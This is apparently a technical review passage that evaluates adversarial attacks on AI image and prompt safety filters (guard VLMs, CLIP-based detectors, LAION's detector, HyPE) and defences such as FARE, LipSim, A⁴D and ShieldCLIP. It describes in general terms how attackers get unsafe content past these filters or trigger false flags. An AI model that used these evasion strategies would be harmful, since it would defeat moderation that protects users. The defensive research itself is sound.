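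The results don't directly contradict those of UnsafeBench, because Shi and colleagues' budget of 8/255 is about three times UnsafeBench's 0.01. They also allowed 2,000 steps instead of 100 and tested no prototype-based classifiers. Still, doubling their budget raised the success rate by only 2 to 5 points, so the attack may remain effective with budgets below 8/255. The choice of attack had a larger effect. Three earlier methods succeeded on 41% to 69% of the photographs, and testing only those would have made the guard models look much safer.

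Llama Guard 3 Vision can also miss harmful content after an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a test by Meta, its developer, in which image changes with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%. The available evidence therefore doesn't support replacing a prototype-based filter with a VLM for security alone, though a VLM may still be worthwhile because it covers more kinds of harm.

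False alarms can also cause harm. An attacker could post altered holiday photographs online, and a service would then reject ordinary requests from people who downloaded and used them. Shi and colleagues tried to make two guard models assign harmless pictures to a chosen category, such as violence or sexual content, and succeeded in 77% to 81% of cases. A platform that penalises users automatically could therefore punish someone for uploading an ordinary picture of a street.

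Simple image processing gave limited protection. With a budget of 8/255, the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 78.4% of the time without processing, 71.2% after JPEG compression and 61.4% after smoothing. Switching to another model was much more effective, since images made to fool one guard model fooled the others less than 4% of the time.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders. An operator could therefore check an image with a second guard model before blocking it, although requiring both to agree would let more unsafe images through. This protection may be weak when the classifiers share an encoder, as with filters built on the same version of CLIP.

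## Nearest-neighbour detection with an adversarially trained encoder

PGD defeated all four CLIP-based filters in UnsafeBench because small changes to the pixels can move a CLIP embedding a long way. New prototypes or thresholds don't fix this, because an attacker can still move the embedding almost anywhere. Croce and colleagues instead trained CLIP further on deliberately altered images and used it in a nearest-neighbour detector. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, this detector flagged 75.0% of unsafe images, compared with 4.2% for the same detector with ordinary CLIP.

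### The detector and the attacker

The 1,500 stored images, all from a public collection, are split equally between neutral, pornographic and sexually suggestive pictures. A new image gets the class of the stored image it most resembles. The suggestive pictures serve as a buffer class. A match with one indicates that the detector is unsure, and a service could send the new image to a moderator. Only the encoder is trained. TikTok's example bank uses the same kind of comparison in production.

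The simulated grey-box attacker knows the encoder but not the stored images. They alter an unsafe image so that its embedding moves towards the embeddings of 16 safe images of their own. An embedding close to those of 16 typical safe images will probably also be close to those of some stored safe images, so keeping the stored images secret may not offer much protection.

### Two ways to train the encoder

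Adversarial training alternates between searching for the perturbation within a budget that most damages the current encoder's output and updating the encoder to handle the perturbed image better. Over many images, this makes the embedding less sensitive to changes in the pixels, so an attacker needs a larger budget for the same effect.

The difficulty with CLIP is deciding what the encoder should learn to preserve. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training breaks the link between images and texts that lets CLIP recognise categories from their names. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), a method by Mao and colleagues, therefore keeps the texts in the training objective. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder, $X_i$ a training image of class $y_i$, and $t_k$ the phrase "A photo of …" with the name of class $k$.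 TeCoA minimises

$$\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(X_i+\delta),\,\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(X_i+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

The fraction is the probability of the correct class, as in CLIP's own loss. The maximum is reached at the perturbation $\delta$ that makes this probability smallest, and training then adjusts $\phi$ to raise the probability. The text encoder stays fixed.

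*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this objective. The training texts name only the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the objective does not prevent the encoder from distorting its embeddings of other content. The objective also uses only cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. This is a problem because many VLMs use embeddings without scaling them to length 1.

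Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and minimises

$$\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\bigl\|\phi(X_i+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(X_i)\bigr\|_2^2$$

The new embedding of a perturbed image should stay close to the original embedding of the clean image. The objective also covers clean images, because $\delta=0$ is within the budget. If these two embeddings are at most $r$ apart for every allowed perturbation, then the new embedding of the clean image is within $r$ of the original, and no allowed perturbation can move the new embedding by more than $2r$.

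Schlarmann and colleagues trained with FARE for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They also improved TeCoA's training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA used a two-step search for perturbations with a budget of only 1/255, and that a ten-step search with other changes worked better. Later methods combine the ideas behind FARE and TeCoA. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which trains on an adversarial task while keeping the model's predictions close to the original's, and AdvFLYP, which trains on image-text pairs from the web and keeps both predictions and embeddings close.

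### Why existing text embeddings still work

An operator who switches to a FARE encoder can keep text prototypes made with the original CLIP. Let $a$ be an image's original embedding, $b$ its new embedding and $t$ a text embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine with the text can change only by a limited amount:

$$|\cos(a,t)-\cos(b,t)|\;\le\;\left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\|_2\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|a-b\|_2}{\|a\|_2}$$

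The first step holds because the text embedding is scaled to length 1, so it can't magnify a difference between two vectors. In the second step, one factor of $\|a-b\|/\|a\|$ accounts for the movement from $a$ to $b$ and another for their different scaling. The same algebra applies if $b$ is the embedding of a perturbed image.

If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.1, for example, its cosine with any text changes by at most 0.02, which would be just enough to cancel a margin of 0.02. An operator can therefore safely keep a threshold only if the embedding moves by well under 1% of its length, and training doesn't guarantee this for every image.

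In practice, the embeddings move enough to reduce accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested their encoders on 13 image collections by matching each image to class names. Ordinary CLIP got 71.6% right on average, compared with 60.2% after FARE and 56.2% after TeCoA. TeCoA did better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training, with 67.1% against 62.6%. Accuracy fell much further on some unfamiliar content. With a larger CLIP encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE reduced accuracy on satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. A filter with text prototypes should therefore keep working after the switch, but its operator needs to measure its errors and tune its thresholds again.

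The FARE encoder can also replace CLIP inside a VLM without retraining the rest of the model. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA at a budget of 4/255, they could make the original version output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts, but in none with the FARE encoder. On clean images, LLaVA's average score across four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE and to 55.2 with the TeCoA encoder. The same replacement might help a guard model that uses CLIP, although the researchers tested only general-purpose VLMs.

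### Results in both directions

Croce and colleagues trained their encoders with a budget of 4/255 and attacked the detector with twice that. The table shows the percentage of images the detector classified correctly. An image assigned to the buffer class counts as an error.

| Encoder | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
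| CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |

FARE barely reduced accuracy on clean images, whereas accuracy fell by 11 points in the tests with class names, possibly because this detector compares images only with other images. An operator who uses FARE may therefore lose less accuracy by comparing inputs with stored images than with phrases. TeCoA did much worse on clean images, and its results depended on the encoder's architecture. With a different version of CLIP, the TeCoA detector recognised only 32.2% of clean unsafe images, compared with 94.8% for the FARE detector.

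After the attack, the FARE detector put 6.4% of unsafe images in the buffer class and classified 18.6% as safe. If moderators reviewed the buffer class, only the 18.6% would get through, compared with 89.0% for ordinary CLIP. Without an attack, the share of unsafe images classified as safe rose from 0.2% with ordinary CLIP to 1.2% with FARE. Even this small increase could matter on a platform with many unsafe uploads and few attackers.

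Safe images were easier to attack than unsafe ones. The FARE detector classified 34.2% of attacked safe images as unsafe and put another 15.2% in the buffer class. Croce and colleagues consider attacks that hide unsafe images more concerning, which makes sense for filtering a dataset. For a platform that penalises users, wrongly flagging about a third of attacked safe images would also be a serious problem.

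Another experiment helps explain why the FARE encoder is harder to fool. The researchers started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but with FARE it showed the photograph's subject, colours and structure, and sometimes small details such as text. An attacker apparently has to add visible parts of a picture to get close to its FARE embedding, which is difficult when only small pixel changes are allowed.

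Embeddings from a robust encoder could also compromise privacy, because someone who obtains them could reconstruct much of the original pictures, even if the operator stored only embeddings to avoid keeping sensitive pictures.

### The LAION detector under attack

The builders of LAION-5B revised it after links to child sexual abuse material were found in it. They compared images with hashes of known material and used the LAION detector to remove 176 million images. Croce and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter unsafe images so that the detector fails to flag them and they end up in a future version.

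They compared the LAION detector with their own, using only the safe and unsafe stored images because the LAION detector has no buffer class. The table again shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Detector | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 98.2 | 13.1 |
| Stored images, ordinary CLIP | 99.4 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
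| Stored images, CLIP with FARE | 98.4 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| LAION detector or FARE flags | 99.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 9.3 |

In this test, the attacker knew the LAION detector's encoder but not the small classifier on top. When the researchers gave the attacker white-box access, the detector misclassified every perturbed image, safe or unsafe. Its 28.2% therefore depends on the small classifier's weights staying secret.

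### Two detectors with one decision

In the last row of the table, an image is flagged if either detector flags it. This catches unsafe images that only one detector recognises, but it also wrongly flags every safe image that either detector rejects.

After the attack, the LAION detector missed 71.8% of unsafe images and the FARE detector missed 17.2%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss 12.3% of the images (0.718 × 0.172). In fact, both missed 9.0%, so at least one detector caught the other 91.0%.

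That estimate is conservative in one respect, because Croce and colleagues attacked each detector separately. An image could count as missed even if it took two different altered versions to fool the two detectors, whereas a real attacker uploads a single file that has to fool both. The pair would catch at least 91.0% if the separate attacks were as strong as possible, but the white-box result for the LAION detector shows that the attack on it was not. If the LAION detector missed everything, the estimate for the pair would fall to 82.8%, the share that the FARE detector catches by itself.

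To get a safe image flagged, an attacker needs to fool only one detector. The pair passed 9.3% of attacked safe images, fewer than either detector alone. Adding a third detector under the same rule would make false alarms easier to trigger.

The pair's extra false flags on clean images, noted in the first section, would also add up across a large dataset. LAION removed 176 million images, about 3% of its dataset. If the test's error rates applied to the whole dataset, the pair would wrongly remove about 600 million harmless images, and the LAION detector about 100 million. Croce and colleagues consider the extra losses acceptable for a dataset, where no one is waiting for a particular image. On a platform, each error would affect a user, so it might be better to block an image when both detectors flag it and send it to a moderator when only one does.

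### How far the protection extends

The attacker in these tests didn't know the stored images, and Croce and colleagues don't report testing the FARE detector against one who did. Knowing them could help an attacker, because the detector calls an image safe if one stored safe image is more similar to it than every stored unsafe image. The attacker could then aim for the nearest safe image instead of moving towards 16 others. The 75.0% is therefore probably an upper limit against a white-box attacker with the same budget.

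In a smaller experiment, the researchers stored 500 pictures of guns and 500 of animals and everyday objects, then tried to find guns in ImageNet. Ordinary CLIP recognised 99.1% of the gun images before an attack with a budget of 8/255 and 9.9% after it, while the FARE encoder recognised 98.0% before and 92.4% after. This suggests that the protection extends beyond pornography, but the test images came from the same dataset the researchers had used to train the encoder. That may explain why it recognised a larger share of the attacked gun images than of the attacked pornographic ones. Neither experiment covers hate symbols or other content whose meaning depends on context.

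Both detection tests limited the change to each pixel value. An attacker could instead make larger changes to a few pixels, which researchers measure by the length of the whole perturbation as a vector:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

Croce and colleagues tested such changes only on a different task, in which the encoder picks which of two images people find more similar to a third. On NIGHTS, a collection of these comparisons, ordinary CLIP matched people's choices 87.2% of the time on clean images and never after an attack with $\|\delta\|_2\le3$. The FARE encoder matched them 90.6% of the time on clean images and 66.1% after the attack, although it was trained only on changes limited per pixel. On BAPPS, another collection, it matched them only 6.0% of the time after the attack. Some of the protection therefore carries over to this kind of change, but how much depends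 on the images.

The researchers also checked on NIGHTS whether their attack was too weak. Running it for up to 1,000 steps instead of 50 made no difference under the per-pixel limit, an attack that doesn't use gradients found no further errors, and allowing large enough changes brought accuracy to zero. These checks make gradient masking unlikely. They don't cover changes outside both limits, such as the painting effects and image grids that got past filters in UnsafeBench.

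### LipSim: a mathematical guarantee

Certified robustness replaces attack tests with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the decision. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built an image encoder with this property.

The encoder $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can't move further than its input:

$$\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

Every layer satisfies this limit, so the whole network does too.

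To see how this leads to a guarantee, take an encoder whose embeddings have length 1 and the risk score $r(X)=f(X)\cdot(u-v)$ from the first section, with an unsafe reference $u$ and a safe one $v$. A perturbation can change this score by at most

$$|r(X+\delta)-r(X)|\le\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|_2\,\|u-v\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2\,\|u-v\|_2$$

With a threshold of zero, the decision can't change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\frac{|r(X)|}{\|u-v\|_2}$$

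The number $R$ is the certified radius. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.70 with the unsafe reference and 0.60 with the safe one, and the cosine between the two references is 0.5. Then $r(X)=0.10$ and $\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{2-2\times0.5}=1$, so no perturbation shorter than 0.10 can change the decision. The detector can calculate $R$ for each image with almost no extra computation. Randomized smoothing, another way to certify decisions, has to run the encoder on many noisy copies of each image.

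Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines three ordinary encoders. They then trained LipSim further on NIGHTS, requiring a minimum gap between the similarities of the two candidate images. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that LipSim got right on clean images and with a guarantee at three radii.

| Gap demanded in training | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
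|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

DreamSim gets 96.2% right on clean images, so the guarantee lowers clean accuracy by at least 10 points. A larger gap gives larger radii but lowers clean accuracy further. The radii are also very small compared with the perturbations in the attacks above. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 12. A perturbation of length 0.14 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than a tenth of 1/255.

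Beyond these radii, LipSim's robustness depends on the attack, as with any other encoder. Ghazanfari and colleagues reported 61.8% accuracy on NIGHTS after an attack of length 3. Croce and colleagues measured 46.6% and 53.1% for two versions of LipSim at the same length. The clean scores in the two papers also differ somewhat, so the models or test conditions may have differed.

LipSim did poorly as a detector. With the version trained for the larger gap, the nearest-neighbour detector recognised 65.8% of unsafe images when they were clean and 26.2% after the attack with a budget of 8/255. Croce and colleagues suggest that LipSim's simpler architecture may explain the low clean accuracy. FARE offers no guarantee, but for now it would give an operator more practical protection than LipSim, whose guarantee covers only changes too small to matter.

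### Detecting the perturbation itself

A service could also look for signs that someone has altered an image and reject it whatever it shows. Krakover and colleagues propose doing this with CLIP and the ten phrases about noise and tampering mentioned in the first section. Their detector, called A⁴D, works in three steps:

1. It embeds 200 clean images and computes the cosine of each with the ten phrases.
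2. It rescales the cosines for each phrase to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and finds the direction $v_1$ in which the clean images vary most.
3. For a new image, it rescales the ten cosines in the same way to get a vector $\tilde u$, and computes the score $s=\tilde u\cdot v_1$. A higher score means that the image is more likely to contain a perturbation.

Detection takes about 9 milliseconds per image and needs no access to the classifier under attack. Krakover and colleagues tested it on images altered to fool four ordinary image classifiers. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance). For the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, it was only 0.63 to 0.86. The researchers found that these two attacks mostly change pixels along the edges of objects, where the changes look less like noise.

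An AUC doesn't show how many ordinary uploads the detector would reject at a usable threshold. The detector's 200 clean images have to resemble those it will later check, and many uploads are compressed, filtered or grainy. The researchers also chose phrases that worked well on a validation set, so results may be worse for new kinds of attack.

Krakover and colleagues don't report any test against an attacker who knows about the detector; all their attacks aimed only to fool the image classifier. An informed attacker could use the public CLIP encoder and the published phrases to keep the detector's score low while fooling the classifier. They wouldn't know the 200 clean images, but could probably estimate $v_1$ from their own. Meeting both goals might require a larger budget, but there is little reason to assume it's impossible. Croce and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and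 Wagner bypassed ten earlier methods of detecting adversarial images.

An attack on a safety filter might also evade the detector if both use the same version of CLIP, even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. The attack by Croce and colleagues moves an image's embedding towards those of ordinary safe pictures. The detector computes its score from that embedding, so a successful attack could also cause it to score the image as clean.

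Combining the detector with a FARE encoder would avoid this overlap, but the service would have to run both FARE and ordinary CLIP. This is because the detector relies on ordinary CLIP's sensitivity to small changes, which FARE is designed to remove.

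## Hyperbolic embeddings: marking out a safe region

The filters described so far mostly store words, pictures or learned vectors for unsafe content, so each can miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. In one-class detection, the operator instead collects harmless examples, fits a region around them in the embedding space, and flags whatever falls outside. Harmless examples are plentiful, and the operator doesn't need a list of banned concepts. But the method works only if the region includes harmless inputs and excludes harmful ones.

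With ordinary CLIP embeddings, a region around harmless prompts would probably also contain many harmful ones. Two recent systems therefore use an encoder that places harmful content further from a central point. Both work in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has more room far from the centre than flat space does.

### Hyperbolic space

In flat space, a circle of radius $r$ has a circumference of $2\pi r$. In hyperbolic space with a curvature of −1, the circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$, which grows exponentially with $r$. The two are close at a radius of 1 (6.3 in flat space and 7.4 in hyperbolic space), but at a radius of 5 the flat circumference is 31 and the hyperbolic one is 466.

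This suits hierarchies because the number of branches in a tree also grows exponentially with depth. A tree that splits in two at every level has 1,024 branches after ten levels. Hyperbolic space has room for all of them at the same distance from the centre, so general concepts can lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

In the version that both systems use, called the Lorentz model, a point $x$ consists of an ordinary vector $\tilde x$ and one extra coordinate, $x_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\|\tilde x\|^2}$. The number $\kappa$ sets how strongly the space curves. The distance between two points is

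$$d(x,y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\,\text{arccosh}\bigl(\kappa\,(x_0y_0-\tilde x\cdot\tilde y)\bigr)$$

Suppose that $\kappa=1$ and two points each lie 3 units from the origin, in perpendicular directions. They are 5.3 units apart, compared with 4.2 in flat space. The shortest path between them is therefore nearly as long as the route through the origin, which is 6 units. This resembles a tree, where the path between two branches has to go back through the point where they split.

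For the origin $o$, $\tilde o$ is zero and the formula simplifies to

$$d(x,o)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\,\text{arccosh}(\sqrt\kappa\,x_0)$$

Both systems use this distance as their risk score.

### HySAC: placing unsafe content further out

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, further trained CLIP to produce hyperbolic embeddings. They call the result HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP). Their training data, the ViSU collection, consists of 165,000 groups of four: a safe image with its caption, and an unsafe image and caption based on a similar scene. The unsafe items cover 20 kinds of harm. Training aims for this order of distances from the origin:

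$$\text{safe text}<\text{safe image}<\text{unsafe text}<\text{unsafe image}$$

A caption comes before its image because it leaves out details and is therefore more general. The method also treats unsafe content as a special case of the safe content it was based on. A violent scene isn't literally a kind of peaceful one, but this modelling choice gives training a consistent direction in which to move unsafe content.

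The contrastive loss has the same general form as CLIP's but uses negative hyperbolic distance instead of cosine similarity. It matches safe images with safe texts and unsafe images with unsafe texts. Two more terms match safe images with unsafe texts and unsafe images with safe texts, which keeps items about the same scene together.

A second loss puts them in order, using entailment cones. Each point $q$ has a cone that opens away from the origin, and anything that is a special case of $q$ should lie inside it. The angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

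$$\omega(q)=\arcsin\frac{0.2}{\sqrt\kappa\,\|\tilde q\|}$$

With $\kappa=1$, this is 30° for a vector $\tilde q$ of length 0.4 and about 24° for one of length 0.5, so cones become narrower further out. Let $\phi(p,q)$ be the angle at $q$ between the outward direction and the direction to $p$. The loss for a point $p$ that belongs in the cone is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\phi(p,q)-\omega(q)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when $p$ is inside the cone and grows as $p$ moves away from it. Training applies this loss three times, to place the safe image in the safe text's cone, the unsafe text in the safe image's cone, and the unsafe image in the unsafe text's cone.

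HySAC can also return safe results for an unsafe search query by moving the query's embedding towards the origin before the search. Given an unsafe caption and a mixture of safe and unsafe images, it ranked the safe counterpart first in 30.5% of cases, compared with 2.0% for CLIP. Without the cone that links safe images to unsafe texts, the figure was 1.4%.

### How well distance works as a risk score

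Poppi and colleagues used HySAC as a classifier by flagging images whose distance from the origin exceeded a threshold. They tested it on 1,000 nude images and on a mixed set of 205 unsafe and 237 safe images. The table shows their reported error rates in percent.

| Threshold | Nude images missed | Mixed set, safe images flagged | Mixed set, unsafe images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
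| 0.52 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.53 | 10.8 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.54 | 40.4 | 3.6 | 23.1 |

The main results, 99.5% accuracy on the nude images and 78.9% on the mixed set, come from different thresholds (0.52 and 0.53), and no single threshold achieves both. The scores are also so close together that raising the threshold from 0.52 to 0.54 increases the share of nude images missed from 0.5% to 40.4%.

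The figures for the mixed set don't quite fit together, because a false-flag rate of 16.5% and a miss rate of 6.8% would imply an accuracy of at least 83.5%. The rates may be shares of all 442 images, since 53.6% is exactly the share of safe images in the set. In that case, HySAC flagged about 31% of the safe images at a threshold of 0.53. On either reading, it missed fewer unsafe images than the LAION detector, which had a miss rate of 11.0%, but flagged many more safe ones than the LAION detector's 0.1%. The safe images contained no people, so the test doesn't show how often HySAC would flag ordinary photographs of people.

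It isn't clear how much the hyperbolic geometry contributes. The circumference of a circle with radius 0.53 is at most about 54% longer than in flat space, even with the strongest curvature that training allows, so these embeddings make little use of the exponential growth. The researchers also trained a flat version, whose distances didn't separate safe from unsafe content. But that version may have trained badly, because they kept the settings chosen for HySAC. Given an unsafe image, it ranked the matching safe caption among its first ten results in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 32.9% for CLIP.

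The researchers didn't test HySAC against adversarial perturbations. They built it from CLIP without adversarial training, so small pixel changes can probably move its embeddings much as they move CLIP's.

### HyPE: a radius around harmless prompts

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, which also contains one of the outside tests of Latent Guard, presents a prompt detector called HyPE. HyPE uses HySAC's text encoder unchanged and learns only the radius $R$ of a region around the origin. It flags a prompt if the distance $d(x,o)$ from the prompt's embedding $x$ to the origin $o$ is greater than $R$. The origin therefore acts as the only safety prototype, and $R$ is the threshold.

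HyPE adapts an older one-class method that fits the smallest possible ball around a set of examples. Given the embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of harmless prompts, training minimises

$$\frac12R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;d(x_i,o)-R\bigr)$$

The first term favours a small region, and the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. To see what $\nu$ does, let $m$ be the number of training prompts outside the region. Increasing $R$ slightly raises the first term at a rate of $R$ and lowers the second at a rate of $m/(\nu n)$. The two balance when

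$$\frac{m}{n}=\nu R$$

The developers chose $\nu=0.0325$. At a radius of 0.5, about 1.6% of the harmless training prompts would fall outside, so $\nu$ largely determines how many false alarms the operator accepts on familiar prompts.

Only HyPE's radius was trained solely on harmless prompts, although its developers describe the detector that way. The encoder had already learned from pairs of safe and unsafe content, and the developers chose $\nu$ using a validation set that included harmful prompts. Their results therefore don't show that a one-class detector can recognise harm without having seen examples of it.

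They compared HyPE with Latent Guard and four other detectors:

| Prompts | HyPE precision | HyPE recall | HyPE F1 | Best F1 of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MMA, altered | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| ViSU, altered | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

HyPE's large lead on ViSU is partly due to its training, since its encoder and radius both come from that collection. On other collections, its lead was small or absent. But it passed 99% of ordinary photo captions, while Latent Guard passed 84%.

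### Unusual but harmless, ordinary but harmful

A one-class detector can be expected to flag harmless inputs that differ from its training examples. The developers' test with translated prompts shows this clearly. They trained HyPE on English prompts and then translated the ViSU test set by machine. Because the set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, precision and recall reveal how many safe ones it flagged:

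| Language | Precision | Recall | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.90 | 33% |
| French | 0.75 | 0.87 | 29% |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.84 | 24% |

HyPE flagged about 17 times as many safe prompts in Spanish as in English, even though the prompts had the same meaning. Its F1 in Spanish was still much higher than Latent Guard's, 0.81 compared with 0.48. But it flagged a third of the safe Spanish prompts, which is too many for a service with many Spanish-speaking users. Such a service could translate prompts into English first, or fit a separate radius for each language.

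Harmless English prompts on sensitive subjects caused the same problem. The SneakyPrompt collection contains 182 harmful prompts, each with a harmless version that the developers checked by hand. A precision of 0.68 means HyPE flagged about 80 of the harmless versions, or 44%. One of them describes a woman in lingerie dancing with a man. The 99% success rate on photo captions doesn't reflect such cases, because most captions describe everyday scenes unrelated to sensitive subjects.

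The opposite error occurs when a harmful request resembles an ordinary one. HyPE missed 34% of 340 harmful prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that people posted online. Many I2P prompts don't look harmful as text. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 classified only 22.4% of I2P prompts as harmful, although 38.1% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the collection were harmful. No radius can separate such prompts from harmless ones if the encoder places both at the same distance.

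HyPE also uses only an input's distance from the origin, not its direction. It therefore can't identify the kind of harm it has found, so an operator can't, for example, permit medical nudity while blocking pornography. Changing the radius makes the filter stricter or more lenient for every subject at once. Scoring an input against both safe and unsafe groups, as Representational Contrastive Scoring does, might avoid some of these errors, but the operator would then need unsafe examples again.

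### Attacks on HyPE

The attackers who altered the prompts in the results above weren't trying to change HyPE's decision. For MMA, the attacker knew the encoder but ignored the radius, and HyPE caught 93% of the prompts. For ViSU, the attacker changed words to get past a simple word filter, and HyPE caught 67%.

In another test, the attacker could see each detector's decisions and paraphrased prompts until one passed. HyPE caught 67% of the ViSU prompts when the attack paraphrased 40% of each prompt, and 58% when it paraphrased 60%. The text classifier NSFW-Classifier caught nearly as many, 65% and 57%, but with much lower precision, and Latent Guard caught none.

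The hardest test used a white-box attacker who knew both the encoder and the radius. The attacker tried to keep the prompt's original meaning while moving its embedding into the safe region, and a weight from 0 to 1 set the importance of evasion. HyPE's recall on 1,000 prompts fell as this weight increased:

| Weight on evasion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

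The developers conclude that an attacker can evade HyPE only by giving up most of the prompt's harmful intent. They support this with examples of prompts and images, but they don't report how many of the prompts that got through still produced harmful images. At a weight of 0.3, a fifth of the prompts passed, and even if only a small share of those produced harmful images, that would matter to a service under constant attack. The attack also ran for only ten rounds, so a longer search might have found prompts that evaded HyPE and kept more of their meaning.

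### HyPS: rewriting a flagged prompt

Instead of refusing a flagged prompt, a service can pass it to HyPS, a companion program that looks for the words most responsible for the high score. It measures how strongly the score responds to each token's embedding and adds up the results for each word. The developers tested three ways of changing these words:

1. Delete them.
2. Replace each with an antonym from a thesaurus, or delete it if there is none.
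3. Replace each with an antonym, or have a language model choose a harmless substitute if there is none.

After the changes, HyPE stopped flagging 65% to 85% of the prompts. Deletion worked most often but lost the most meaning, and the language-model method worked least often. Substitution can also produce nonsense. In one example from the paper, a tennis player with a gun became a player with "a green and nose-dive at other players".

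That test used HyPE both to detect unsafe prompts and to judge the results. A separate test used 3,702 unsafe captions from UnsafeBench to search for images with CLIP. The first result was never safe with the original captions, but it was safe about 49% of the time after HyPS rewrote them. Since about half of the first results were still unsafe, a service that uses HyPS would also need to check the images.

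### Encoders that redirect unsafe inputs

Another group of encoders moves unsafe inputs towards safe meanings before a generator or search engine uses them. The user gets a harmless result, and the system doesn't have to check whether to block anything.

Safe-CLIP (2024) was trained on ViSU to give each unsafe text or image an embedding close to that of its safe counterpart. SafeR-CLIP (2026) instead keeps each unsafe concept near its closest safe alternative, so embeddings move less. ShieldCLIP (2026), from some of the researchers behind Safe-CLIP and HySAC, addresses a problem in the training data. Safe-CLIP treats every generated caption and image as unsafe, but an instruction to write or draw something harmful doesn't always produce it. For instance, a caption about fraud may lead to a picture of an ordinary office.

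In ShieldCLIP's new dataset of 195,000 groups, 47.7% of the generated pairs contained at least one safe item. Poppi and colleagues therefore labelled each caption and image separately. If $\bar t$ is an unsafe caption, $t$ its safe counterpart, $\psi$ the new text encoder and $\psi_{\text{orig}}$ the original, the main redirection loss for texts is

$$-\cos\bigl(\psi(\bar t),\,\psi_{\text{orig}}(t)\bigr)$$

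Images have a loss of the same form. Safe items keep their original embeddings as targets, and further terms keep images and captions aligned.

The table shows the percentage of harmful results for each encoder. The first three columns cover images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from prompts in three collections. The last two cover the first result of searches that used an unsafe caption or image as the query.

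| Encoder | I2P | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | Caption query | Image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 | 41.7 | 62.5 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8 | 8.0 | 21.3 | 62.9 | 71.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 20.8 |

HySAC returned harmful results for 32.1% of caption queries and 79.4% of image queries, so moving towards the origin redirected image queries less reliably than caption queries.

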